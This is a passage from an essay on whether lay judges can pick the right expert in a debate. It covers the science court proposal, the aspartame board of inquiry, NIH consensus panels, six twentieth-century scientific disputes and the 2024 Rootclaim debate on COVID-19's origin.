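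Kantrowitz ran a few less formal hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth. One was on the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and others were on missile defence. Mazur thought the hearings were valuable as education. He also noticed that few factual disagreements remained after the preliminary exchanges, and that the available data could not resolve those that did. He therefore concluded that a science court did not need judges, since they would usually have to report that the answer was unknown.

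Missing data is a different problem from an expertise gap. A more expert judge can't supply data that nobody has collected, and the formal models of debate don't cover this case because they assume that at least one debater could know the answer. But Mazur was generalising from a few ongoing controversies, which may have remained unresolved because the data were missing. A competent judge would still be useful where one side is wrong and won't admit it.

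### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to running a science court. In 1974 it approved aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G. D. Searle. The neuroscientist John Olney and the consumer lawyer James Turner objected, and the FDA put its approval on hold. In 1980 it referred the dispute to a public board of inquiry of three university scientists, with backgrounds in neuroscience, pathology and nutrition. They held a public hearing with Searle, the FDA's own scientists and the critics. The FDA's rules called for a scientific inquiry instead of a trial, so the participants had no general right to cross-examine each other.

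The board rejected Olney's argument that normal consumption of aspartame would damage the brain. But it was not convinced that rat studies had ruled out brain tumours, and it recommended withholding approval until more tests were done. In July 1981 the FDA's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board on tumours and approved aspartame for dry foods. Hayes interpreted the rat studies differently and cited a new Japanese study that had found no increase in tumours.

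Part of the disagreement was over how often untreated rats develop brain tumours, which is the baseline needed to interpret the number in treated rats. A scientist from a neighbouring field may not know this rate. The board and the commissioner reached different conclusions even though both had scientific or medical training.

Later research has not confirmed the fear of brain tumours, and regulators in the United States and Europe still allow aspartame. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as possibly carcinogenic, but mainly because of limited evidence about liver cancer. Hayes therefore seems to have been right that it was safe to approve. The board could also have been right, because it found only that the existing studies had not ruled out that aspartame causes tumours. The law required Searle to show that its product was safe, and reasonable people could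 disagree about whether it had done so by 1980.

### Panels without advocates

In 1977, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began a series of consensus conferences on medical treatments and tests. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, modeled them on the science court, but they had no opposing advocates. *Consensus Development at NIH* (Jacoby, 1993) describes how they worked. A committee spent a year or more choosing questions, speakers and a panel of 10 to 15 people, including researchers, doctors, statisticians and members of the public. The panel listened to the speakers for a day and a half, wrote its conclusions that afternoon and evening, and presented them for public comment the next morning.

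Jacoby considers it a serious weakness that no one had the job of defending a position or questioning the opposing speakers. At a 1984 conference on whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease, supporters dominated and opponents were underrepresented. Jacoby says this damaged the credibility of the panel's predictable recommendation to lower cholesterol. Some panels also had too little time to sort out conflicting evidence and settled for statements that were easy to agree on. In 1992, for instance, a panel endorsed keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder as largely safe when done by a competent surgeon, but did not explain how patients could find one.

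Jacoby thinks cross-examination would have produced stronger conclusions, but he doesn't compare panels that used it with panels that didn't. The cholesterol conference is also an awkward example for him, because its panel was broadly right despite hearing mostly one side. Large trials in the 1990s showed that lowering cholesterol with drugs called statins prevents heart attacks. One-sided hearings are still risky, because the panel would have heard much the same evidence if that side had been wrong.

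Some of the conferences also came too late to matter. Hospitals were already using CAT scanners widely by the time a panel considered them in 1981. Other conferences did affect policy. Both sides were well represented at a 1983 conference on liver transplants, and the government's Medicare insurance programme agreed to pay for the transplants soon afterwards.

NIH retired the programme in 2013, explaining that many organisations now reviewed medical evidence, whereas few had done so when the conferences began. Most of these organisations rely on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies and assess them by rules set in advance. NIH did not base the decision on evidence that panels do worse without advocates.

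### Objections and replies

Many critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that even choosing which factual questions matter depends on political judgments. One of the task force's own example questions supports the critics. Whether the government should ban fluorocarbons because of their effect on the ozone layer is a question about policy as well as chemistry.

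Mazur replied that the separation was easy in practice. One can ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal made people ill without saying what the government should do for the residents. Values that both sides share may affect how scientists phrase or study such a question, but he thought this did no harm because the aim was to remove only the values that divided the sides.

Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, raises a harder objection about how much evidence is enough. Scientists conventionally accept a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5 percent of the time. This limits false alarms but lets real dangers go unnoticed. Suppose a chemical doubles the share of rats that develop tumours, from 10 to 20 percent. A study of 50 exposed and 50 unexposed rats would miss the effect more often than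 it found it. A research scientist may accept that risk, but a health official may not, so one honest judge could call the study negative while another called it worrying.

The task force's answer was to report probabilities and let policymakers decide how much risk to accept. This works if the policymakers can understand the report. Cranor suspects that a report with no policy judgments would be nearly unintelligible to non-experts, which would leave the minister or voter as a lay judge again.

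Other critics thought advocacy would harden positions and reward winning over accuracy. Kantrowitz and his supporters answered that experts in public disputes already behaved like adversaries, but without engaging with each other's arguments. The New York trial gives Kantrowitz's side some support, since Becker and Marino made their claims more precise when they had to answer specific criticism. But they did so in letters sent through a referee, not under public cross-examination, where backing down might have been more embarrassing.

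Someone also has to choose the judges. Kantrowitz hoped to limit bias by choosing them from outside the disputed field, and the task force let both case managers reject candidates. This veto protects each side from a hostile judge, but a side that wants no hearing could reject everyone. At NIH, a single planning committee chose both the speakers and the panel. Jacoby reports that several conference chairs were doing research on their conference's topic or had taken a position on it.

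Some critics also feared that a science court would become an official authority that discouraged dissent. Kantrowitz claimed only "presumptive validity" for its opinions, meaning that people should rely on them until better evidence appeared. Publishing the reasoning would let other scientists challenge it. Critics replied that the public might overlook such qualifications. Mazur thought dropping the judges should satisfy those who feared an authoritarian court, but it would also leave a layperson to decide any question the experts still disagreed about.

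### Politics and accuracy

The science court failed mainly for political reasons. Ford lost the 1976 election, and Jimmy Carter's administration had other priorities, although Carter had endorsed the general idea as a candidate. Kantrowitz later concluded that elected officials did not want an institution that would limit their freedom to present the facts as they wished. The procedure also depended on volunteers, and the side that was already winning had little reason to volunteer. None of this is evidence that the judges would have reached wrong answers.

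There is equally little evidence that science courts would have reached correct verdicts. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) ran experiments on a version for lawsuits that combined opposing advocates with a more active court. Participants preferred it to other ways of handling scientific evidence and thought it would be more accurate. Their opinions matter if a court needs public support, but can't show whether its verdicts would be correct.

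The case for near-expert judges therefore rests mostly on the plausible idea that people who know more science are harder to mislead. To test this, researchers would need to show laypeople and scientists from a neighbouring field the same debate on a question with a known answer. The science court's supporters worked on unresolved controversies, where nobody could check whether a verdict was correct. Their best-documented success was getting hostile experts to state testable claims, which happened before any judge had to decide who was right.

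## Past scientific disputes whose answers are now known

Scientists have since found the answers to many older disputes, unlike those the science court's supporters chose. Researchers can read what the experts told a minister or a committee, see which experts the listeners believed, and compare that choice with what is now known.

However, the historical record is a biased sample, because historians rarely write about a minister who heard two experts and believed the right one. Suppose ministers settle 100 disputes and get 90 right. If historians write about eight of the ten mistakes but only five of the successes, mistakes will make up 62 percent of the cases they describe, even though ministers were wrong only 10 percent of the time.

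Hindsight adds a second bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely than people who didn't know did. The losers of an old dispute therefore tend to look foolish, and accounts of it tend to leave out their better arguments.

Six twentieth-century disputes are worth comparing because experts made conflicting factual claims, records of both sides survive, and later evidence answered at least part of the question. Five of the six are famous, which biases the selection towards mistakes. The sixth, about German radio beams, partly offsets this bias because a politician sided with the right expert. The useful facts about each dispute are who judged it, whether the two sides could answer each other, whether the judge could check any disputed point, who won, and what eventually settled it.

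### Two decisions by Churchill

In June 1940 R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in British air intelligence, came to believe that German bombers could find their targets at night by radio. A plane would fly along one narrow beam and drop its bombs where a second beam crossed it. Jones had only indirect evidence. A German note gave a bearing for something called Knickebein, and as HistoryNet explains, a beam would have a fixed bearing but an ordinary radio beacon would not. A decoded message also linked Knickebein with the German town of Cleves and a position in England.

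The sceptics had two main objections. Air force officers said British crews managed without such a device, so the Germans would not need one. Some scientists thought radio waves this short could not bend far enough around the Earth to reach England. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, raised this objection until Jones talked him out of it. Henry Tizard, who had chaired the committee behind Britain's radar defences, also doubted that the Germans could bomb accurately in this way.

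On 21 June Jones attended a meeting with Churchill, several ministers and the heads of Fighter Command and Bomber Command, according to Travels Through Time's *The Battle of the Beams*. An account from the US National Security Agency says Jones realised that many of them had not grasped the situation. When Churchill asked a technical question, Jones offered to tell the whole story from the start, and spoke for twenty minutes. Some listeners were still sceptical, but Jones also proposed sending aircraft to look for the beams, which the British could then jam or imitate.

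Churchill backed the search. That afternoon a leading specialist in radio waves said the beams could not reach that far, and an official suggested cancelling the flight. Jones replied that the prime minister had ordered the flight. The aircraft found a beam that night.

Churchill could not judge how far radio waves bend, but he could follow the intelligence clues and see that a flight to look for the beam would take little effort, while an undetected beam might do great harm. He therefore had to decide only whether the claim was worth checking. The beam's existence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the details come largely from Jones, who told the story in a 1978 memoir and a 1986 lecture to the RAF Historical Society, and who may have remembered the sceptics as more stubborn than they were.

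Less than two years later, Churchill's government had to judge a forecast that no single flight could test. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a memorandum on 30 March 1942 about bombing German cities. As Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* explains, the government was deciding whether to expand the bomber force or give more resources to the army and navy. Cherwell reasoned in four steps:

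1. Raids on British towns suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. An average bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost.
3. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.
4. If half of their bombs fell on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, about a third of the German population would lose their homes.

Anyone can check the multiplication. Half of 10,000 times 40 tons is 200,000 tons, enough to make at least 20 million people homeless. In his minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, Archibald Sinclair, the minister for the air force, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing" but added conditions about bomber production.

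Tizard disputed the inputs to Cherwell's calculation. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that only a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. Those two changes alone would cut Cherwell's 200,000 tons to 70,000, and Tizard himself estimated no more than about 50,000. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate was about six times too high. On 20 April 1942, Tizard wrote to Cherwell that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Cherwell replied on 22 April that bombing on even Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. The argument then shifted from whether the estimate was right to whether a much smaller effect would still be worth having.

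Ministers could partly check one of the disputed numbers. In 1941 Cherwell had asked an assistant to arrange photographs of the results of British raids. A scientist who later worked on the problem recalled for Web of Stories that only one bomber in three had come within five miles of its target. Ministers needed no physics to see that this made Cherwell's assumption doubtful. But new radar equipment was on the way, and few ministers could judge how much it would improve the bombers' aim.

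The Cabinet accepted Cherwell's paper, but its estimate turned out to be far too high. An American survey after the war found that all Allied bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless, and most of the bombs fell after the middle of 1943. This error does not prove that the policy was wrong, and historians still argue about how much the bombing damaged the German war effort. The dispute was also somewhat more complicated than C. P. Snow made it in his 1961 book *Science and Government*, as quoted on the website justquotes. The air force already had orders to attack cities. In an extract from his letter to Sinclair, Tizard said that the policy needed a much larger scale to succeed, but he did not reject it.

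The two decisions also show that track records, which Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence a novice can have, can mislead. Lindemann backed the right side in 1940, and Tizard doubted it. Someone who relied on that record in 1942 would have trusted Lindemann again and accepted the worse estimate.

### Genetics under Stalin

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their growing conditions, and he rejected the theory that chromosomes carry heredity. In December 1936, geneticists debated Lysenko and his allies at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy. The geneticists' science was much stronger. As Sheehan (1978) recounts, experiments had been turning biologists everywhere against the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and in 1927 H. J. Muller had announced a way to produce mutations artificially.

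An outsider could also have checked one point in the dispute with some help. Gregor Mendel's laws predict that certain crosses between pea plants will give three plants of one type for every one of another. In 1939 one of Lysenko's followers reported that families of peas often departed from this ratio. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov replied in 1940 that they should, because the ratio is an average. In a family of 12 plants, the expected split is nine to three, but chance produces exactly that split only 26 percent of the time. Kolmogorov showed that the results agreed with Mendel's laws. A layperson would still have needed enough probability theory to see why these departures from the ratio were good evidence for the laws.

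By then, power mattered more than argument. Stalin's purges had killed many geneticists and agronomists, although nobody knows how many. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the best-known Soviet geneticist, in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Biologists still criticised Lysenko. In April 1948 even Yuri Zhdanov, who oversaw science for the Communist Party's Central Committee, attacked him for suppressing other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to apologise (*Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

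The academy met again from 31 July to 7 August 1948, at a session that Lysenko organised and Stalin approved (Borinskaya et al., 2019, *Lysenkoism against Genetics*). Lysenko prepared it in secret, and many of his opponents in the academy received no notice, according to *August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A few geneticists did speak. Lysenko then opened his concluding remarks by announcing that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it", and the audience rose to applaud.

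The 1948 session is poor evidence about how well a lay judge learns from debate, because Stalin had made up his mind before it began. Even for 1936, fear and official favour make it hard to know what listeners thought of the arguments. Outside the Soviet Union, the science was not in much doubt. Offord's *Stamping Out Science, 1948* explains that Lysenko's influence began to decline only in the 1950s, after years of failed farming policies. Soviet genetic research did not fully recover until the mid-1960s.

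### The Senate and missile defence

The American dispute over missile defence was far more open. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. Its first task was to protect the underground silos of the Minuteman missiles, America's main land-based nuclear force, from a surprise Soviet attack.

Earlier presidents had heard a similar dispute between generals who wanted a missile defence and scientists who said it would not work. Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that Eisenhower accepted his scientists' advice not to build one. John F. Kennedy criticised that decision as a candidate, but his own advisers soon persuaded him that the technology was inadequate. These were probably good decisions by lay judges, though they are much less famous than what followed. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson heard the same advice from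 almost every past and present government science chief, but he approved a smaller system anyway, under heavy political pressure.

Many independent scientists testified when the Senate considered Nixon's proposal. A senator asked Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, to name scientists outside the Pentagon who supported the system, and Laird named eight. Three of them testified, but Primack and von Hippel, who themselves opposed the system, say that none of the three tried to rebut the technical objections.

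Supporters and opponents of Safeguard were mostly answering different questions. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, separates whether Minuteman needed protection from whether Safeguard could provide it. Supporters concentrated on the need and opponents on the system's weaknesses, so each side left much of the other's case unanswered.

The best-known clash was over what share of Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter calculated 5 percent, while George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, calculated 25 percent. Doty points out that the arithmetic was high-school level and the gap came from the assumptions. One disputed assumption was that the Soviet Union could detect a failed missile and quickly send another to the same target.

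A simplified example shows how much replacing failed warheads could matter. The Nixon administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 SS-9s by the mid-1970s with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads for about 1,000 American silos. Suppose each warhead works 80 percent of the time, and a working one destroys its silo 95 percent of the time. If the attacker has to choose every target in advance, 740 silos face one warhead and 260 face two, and about 19 percent of the silos survive. If the attacker can replace every warhead that fails, there are enough working warheads for each silo to be hit once, and about 5 percent survive. A senator could check this arithmetic but not whether Soviet engineers could make the replacement system work.

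According to Time's *An ABM Primer*, Wohlstetter argued that the United States had to assume the Soviet Union could eventually do whatever America could. His opponents replied that Safeguard would fail even if the threat was real, because it depended on a few large radars that the Soviet Union could attack first. They said it would also help only against attacks within a narrow range of sizes, because enough Minuteman missiles would survive a smaller attack without it, and a larger one would overwhelm it. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), the physicist Richard Garwin compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber for a 300-foot descent.

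On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on a key vote over the Safeguard missile defence system, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. Nixon had lobbied senators hard, so they were not simply choosing between experts. They also lacked information that the administration had. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, found in Nixon's archives that his science adviser had warned him in March that the system "can't really do the job". By early 1970 Nixon's staff knew of an army analysis in which Safeguard's first phase saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. Disclosing such doubts would have reduced the senators' disadvantage in information, though not in engineering knowledge.

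The Defense Department later conceded that a Soviet attack could overwhelm Safeguard, and Congress voted in 1975 to close its only site, soon after the site became fully operational. The system never faced a real attack, but few of its backers still thought it would provide much protection.

Soviet records later showed that the expected threat had also been exaggerated. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the Soviet Union had about 260 SS-9s in 1975, with one warhead each. Even if every one had destroyed a silo, some 740 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would have survived. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy newer missiles with several warheads, but these were less accurate than American intelligence believed. Wohlstetter and Rathjens had disagreed over whether 5 or 25 percent of the Minuteman missiles would survive an attack, but the Soviet force they assumed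 did not exist by the date they were discussing.

### An audit of the experts

After the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to analyse practical decisions, so the society had the skills to check the calculations. In 1971 its committee found that Wohlstetter's calculations were sound, and it criticised Rathjens and several others for errors and biased assumptions.

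The society's audit resembled a science court's verdict, but one side had asked for it and the other had declined to take part. Five members of the society's council opposed publishing it. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter that printed the opponents' replies, objected that the audit had ignored whether Safeguard could protect Minuteman at all. The committee admitted that the debate had failed "to deal with a most fundamental issue", how much protection America's nuclear forces as a whole required. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, answered that the committee had to limit its task somehow.

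The audit also persuaded hardly anyone who knew the subject. Doty found that all but one of the well-informed supporters of missile defence he knew liked the report, and all the opponents he knew criticised it. However, some experienced policymakers who did not know the technology read it carefully and concluded that the criticised scientists had performed badly. They may have been right about those scientists' arithmetic, but anyone who used the audit to judge whether Safeguard would work would have been misled, because the committee had checked a different part of the dispute.

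### When scientists were the judges

Scientists have also failed to settle disputes by argument among themselves. On 26 April 1920, the astronomers Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis spoke at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. Curtis thought the faint spirals visible through telescopes were separate galaxies. Shapley thought they lay in or near our own galaxy, the Milky Way, which he took to be much larger than Curtis believed.

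The meeting later called the "Great Debate" consisted of two 40-minute talks. According to Science News' *A century ago, astronomy's Great Debate foreshadowed today's view of the universe*, Shapley read from a script and barely mentioned the theory that spirals were galaxies, while Curtis, the better speaker, showed slides. Hoskin's *The 'Great Debate'* (1976) notes that the best versions of both cases appeared in print a year later.

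Much of the dispute depended on a measurement. Adriaan van Maanen, a colleague of Shapley's, had compared photographs taken years apart and reported that spirals were visibly rotating. If they were as far away as Curtis thought, they would be turning impossibly fast. At the distance astronomers now accept for one of them, the Pinwheel Galaxy, van Maanen's figures would mean that its stars were moving at about twice the speed of light. Curtis agreed that the measurements would defeat his theory if they were correct, but doubted that they were. The two men had therefore narrowed their disagreement to a point that a judge might rule on, but even an audience of astronomers could not tell that van Maanen was wrong.

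A few years later Edwin Hubble found a star in the Andromeda spiral that brightened and dimmed in a regular cycle. Astronomers can work out such a star's true brightness from the length of its cycle, then compare that with how bright it looks to get its distance. Andromeda was far outside even the Milky Way as Shapley had estimated it, so Curtis was right about the spirals. Shapley had put the Milky Way at about 300,000 light years across and Curtis at about 30,000, and the usual figure today is roughly 100,000. Shapley was right that the Sun is not near the centre.

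Writers disagree about who won the 1920 debate between Shapley and Curtis. An astronomer quoted in Astronomy's *The Great Debate of Shapley and Curtis* suggests that people probably declared Curtis the winner "irrespective of the actual evidence", because Shapley spoke badly and concentrated on the Milky Way. Trimble writes in *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion* that modern accounts tend to leave the impression that Shapley won.

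The dispute over continental drift took far longer to resolve. In the early twentieth century, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and moved apart. As Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*, the coastlines seemed to fit together, and widely separated continents had similar fossils and rocks. Many American geologists rejected the idea, and NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes sarcastic speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York. But Newman (1995) argues in *American Intransigence* that Americans had already discussed drift extensively and that the symposium papers against it were too weak to justify rejecting it.

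According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, Oreskes argues that accepting continental drift would have required American geologists to give up some of their deepest beliefs about how to do science. She disagrees with the explanation often given in textbooks, that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. By the late 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had already suggested that slow currents inside the Earth could carry them, but most sceptics were not persuaded.

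Wegener's critics were right on some points. The forces he proposed were much too weak, and he used measurements that had Greenland moving tens of metres a year, when the real rate is a few centimetres. A geologist who rejected drift because of these errors would still have reached the wrong conclusion about whether continents move.

Decades later, surveys of the ocean floor supplied evidence that neither side had in 1926. Molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field has reversed many times, so if the sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides. Researchers found these stripes in the 1960s, and within a few years most geologists had accepted that continents move.

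### What the six disputes have in common

| Dispute | Judge | Could the sides answer each other? | What could the judge check? | Who won at the time? | What settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German beams, 1940 | Churchill | Yes | Whether an aircraft could find a beam | Jones, who was right | A flight that night |
| Bombing estimates, 1942 | Churchill and his ministers | Yes, by letter | The sums and past accuracy | Cherwell, whose estimate was far too high | The results of the bombing |
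| Soviet genetics, 1936 and 1948 | Party leaders, above all Stalin | Partly in 1936, barely in 1948 | Harvests, and pea counts with expert help | Lysenko, who was wrong | Experiments, then failed farming policies |
| Missile defence, 1969 | US Senate | Yes, but they argued different questions | The sums, but few of the assumptions | Safeguard's supporters, who were probably wrong | Official admissions and Soviet records |
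| Spirals and the Milky Way, 1920 | Astronomers | Partly | Little until better telescopes | Disputed, and each was partly right | Hubble's distance measurement |
| Continental drift, 1920s | Geologists | Yes, over many years | Fossils and rocks, but not movement | In America, the opponents, who were wrong | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor |

We cannot use six hand-picked cases to estimate how often lay judges choose the wrong expert. The table probably makes the political judges look worse than they were in general, because it has no separate rows for the quieter decisions by Eisenhower and Kennedy. Stalin's row provides little evidence about debate.

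New observations did more than further argument to settle most of these disputes. Astronomers and geologists also needed evidence that nobody had yet collected, which suggests that politicians' ignorance was not the only reason. Argument still helped by showing what to look for. Jones told Churchill where a search might find a beam, and Shapley and Curtis agreed on a measurement that could decide between them. In 1940 Churchill could have the answer by the next morning, whereas the Senate would have had to wait years to count the Soviet missiles.

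It is harder to tell how much anyone learned from the arguments themselves. Nobody polled the senators or the astronomers beforehand, so some of those who chose correctly may already have held the right view.

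## Long debates in which beliefs were recorded

In a few recent debates, people wrote down how confident they were before and after hearing the arguments, which nobody did for the senators or the astronomers. Some of these debates lasted hours or months, which gave listeners far more time than most jurors or experimental subjects get.

### Fifteen hours on the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by calculation. Its method multiplies initial odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence, the same kind of ratio that Goldman applies to agreement among experts. Rootclaim concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 had probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer who had never debated before, took the bet. Miller thought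 the virus had passed naturally from animals to people.

Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) gives the fullest account of the debate. Alexander, a blogger, was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each session, the two sides presented arguments of an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf in the session on genes.

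Both sides had to accept the judges. Will van Treuren has a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician who has worked on mathematical virology. Their backgrounds made them much closer to the science court's judges from neighbouring fields than to a jury. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

Miller's main evidence was that the first officially confirmed patient sold goods at the Huanan market, which also sold live wild animals, and that half of the next 40 cases were linked to the market. Wilf's side stressed that Wuhan has one of the world's leading coronavirus laboratories. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human airways and that its closest known relatives lack. Two years before the pandemic, scientists from the laboratory had joined a grant proposal to add such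 sites to bat viruses.

The debaters did narrow some of these disputes. Wilf suggested that the virus had been spreading unnoticed before it reached the market. Miller replied that infections doubled about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and been 256 times as large. A layperson can check that arithmetic but has no way to judge Wilf's answer that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

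Both judges decided for a natural origin. Alexander, who had thought the two explanations about equally likely, finished at 90 percent for a natural origin. Other viewers who published their estimates moved the same way, though people who watch a 15-hour debate and then write about it are an unusual group. One went from about 70 percent for a lab leak to below 5 percent, and another from 60 percent to between 30 and 40. Wilf did not move towards Miller's position, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its estimate for a lab leak.

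In his closing argument, Wilf conceded that Miller had "much more knowledge" of the subject and was probably the best-informed person in the world on it. Goldman's two inferences would therefore favour Miller, who performed better and, as Wilf admitted, knew more. Wilf replied that Miller had won many small arguments but not the large one. That can happen, but judges who cannot evaluate the large argument have to rely on the small ones.

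### Six calculations

Both debaters, both judges and two observers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, worked out odds from the evidence. Alexander collected the figures and reprinted the totals in his follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. The last column below gives the ratio each person assigned to the first known cases being at the market. A ratio of 1,000 means the person judged this 1,000 times as likely if the virus had a natural origin as if it leaked from a lab.

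| | Final odds | Chance of natural origin | Ratio for the market cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural origin | Almost exactly 100% | 4,000 |
| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin | 99.9% | 2,000 |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 285 to 1 for natural origin | 99.7% | 1,000 |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for natural origin | 96% | 330 |
| Alexander | 17 to 1 for natural origin | 94% | 500 |
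| Wilf | 530 to 1 for a lab leak | 0.2% | 2 |

The highest and lowest odds differ by a factor of more than 10²³, or almost 700,000 if Miller's are excluded. Wilf did not fully trust his own result either. After allowing for possible mistakes in the analysis, Rootclaim put the chance of a lab leak at 94 percent.

Most of the gap between Wilf and the judges comes from the market. If Stansifer had used Wilf's ratio of 2 for the market and kept all his other figures, his odds of 1,300 to 1 would have fallen to about 1.3 to 1. Van Treuren's would have become 1.75 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. This change alone would have left neither judge with a clear verdict for Miller.

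Miller argued that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a leak from a laboratory miles away had about that chance of first appearing there. Wilf objected that even a natural outbreak had less than a 3 percent chance of first appearing there. He also thought crowded seafood markets were unusually good places for the virus to spread, because several later outbreaks in places that had been free of COVID-19 were first noticed in such markets. If a leak had even a 1 percent chance of first appearing at the market, a natural outbreak would be at most three times as likely to do so. Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of the later outbreaks to imported food or migrant workers, which could not explain the first one. How likely a leak was to first appear at the market is a much narrower question than where the pandemic began, but answering it still takes some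 epidemiology.

The judges did not base their verdicts on their calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before adding the numbers, and doubted that the method suited the problem. Van Treuren said that such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity". A statistician writing in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) had similar doubts, partly because "lab leak" covers many stories that predict different evidence. Despite expertise in weighing evidence, the statistician had not examined the competing analyses because the biology was intimidating.

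### Did extreme numbers win?

In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the verdict partly on how the two sides presented probabilities. Rootclaim had avoided extreme figures to allow for errors it might have missed. Wilf compared this to DNA evidence, where a match might occur by chance once in a billion people, but laboratories make mistakes far more often, so the match can't be billion-to-one evidence of guilt. Wilf said that, by the same reasoning, he used a ratio of 20 for the furin cleavage site when he could have called it a million-to-one coincidence. Miller made no such allowance. Wilf thought that judges who couldn't decide between the two sides had settled on something like an average, which Miller's larger numbers shifted towards a natural origin.

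The figures support part of this complaint. The judges' ratios were 20 and 25 for the new cleavage site, close to Wilf's cautious number, and 1,000 and 2,000 for the market cases, much closer to Miller's bold one. If one side discounts its evidence for possible error and the other doesn't, a judge who takes both at face value will favour the bolder side. But on the market, the judges mostly accepted Miller's argument rather than simply averaging the two sides' numbers, since the geometric mean of 2 and 4,000 is only about 90.

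Miller's most extreme figure came from a slide that multiplied about 20 improbabilities to reach odds of roughly 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak. (Alexander's table groups the factors differently and so gives a smaller total.) At first Alexander treated the slide as a serious calculation and criticised it for multiplying the improbabilities of features of the virus that might be connected, since a scientist who makes one unusual design choice may be more likely to make another.

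Miller objected that the slide was a joke mocking Rootclaim. During the debate, Wilf had shown how the evidence could produce odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak if nobody allowed for human error, and Miller had responded with extreme odds for the other side. Alexander accepted this account and apologised, explaining that he had let Wilf substitute more moderate figures but had used Miller's first set. Wilf had not believed his 700 million to one either, so the most extreme numbers on both sides were illustrations, though the two did disagree about the market.

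### Persuasion without a known answer

The origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute in late 2026. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the source. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, a former leader of the American pandemic response, had revived the argument that July. In November, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) described a retired intelligence officer's challenge to the government's claim that it could not release more records.

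Researchers also continue to disagree. Weissman (2026) argues that cases were probably widespread before anyone at the market fell ill, while *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* defends the opposite conclusion. Around the time of the Rootclaim verdict, a group of forecasters with strong records put the chance of a natural origin at 75 percent, and a survey of 168 scientists leaned the same way. Both results support a natural origin, but neither is an independent answer that could be used to score the judges. The forecasters had used the debate as one of their sources.

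Persuasion is a change in what a listener believes, and accuracy is how well the belief matches the truth. Alexander was persuaded, since his estimate rose from 50 to 90 percent. He also became more accurate if the virus came from an animal, but if it came from the laboratory, a skilled debater misled him and two scientifically trained judges. The transcript, verdicts and estimates would be the same either way. Later AI debates about COVID-19 avoided this problem by using factual claims with known answers.

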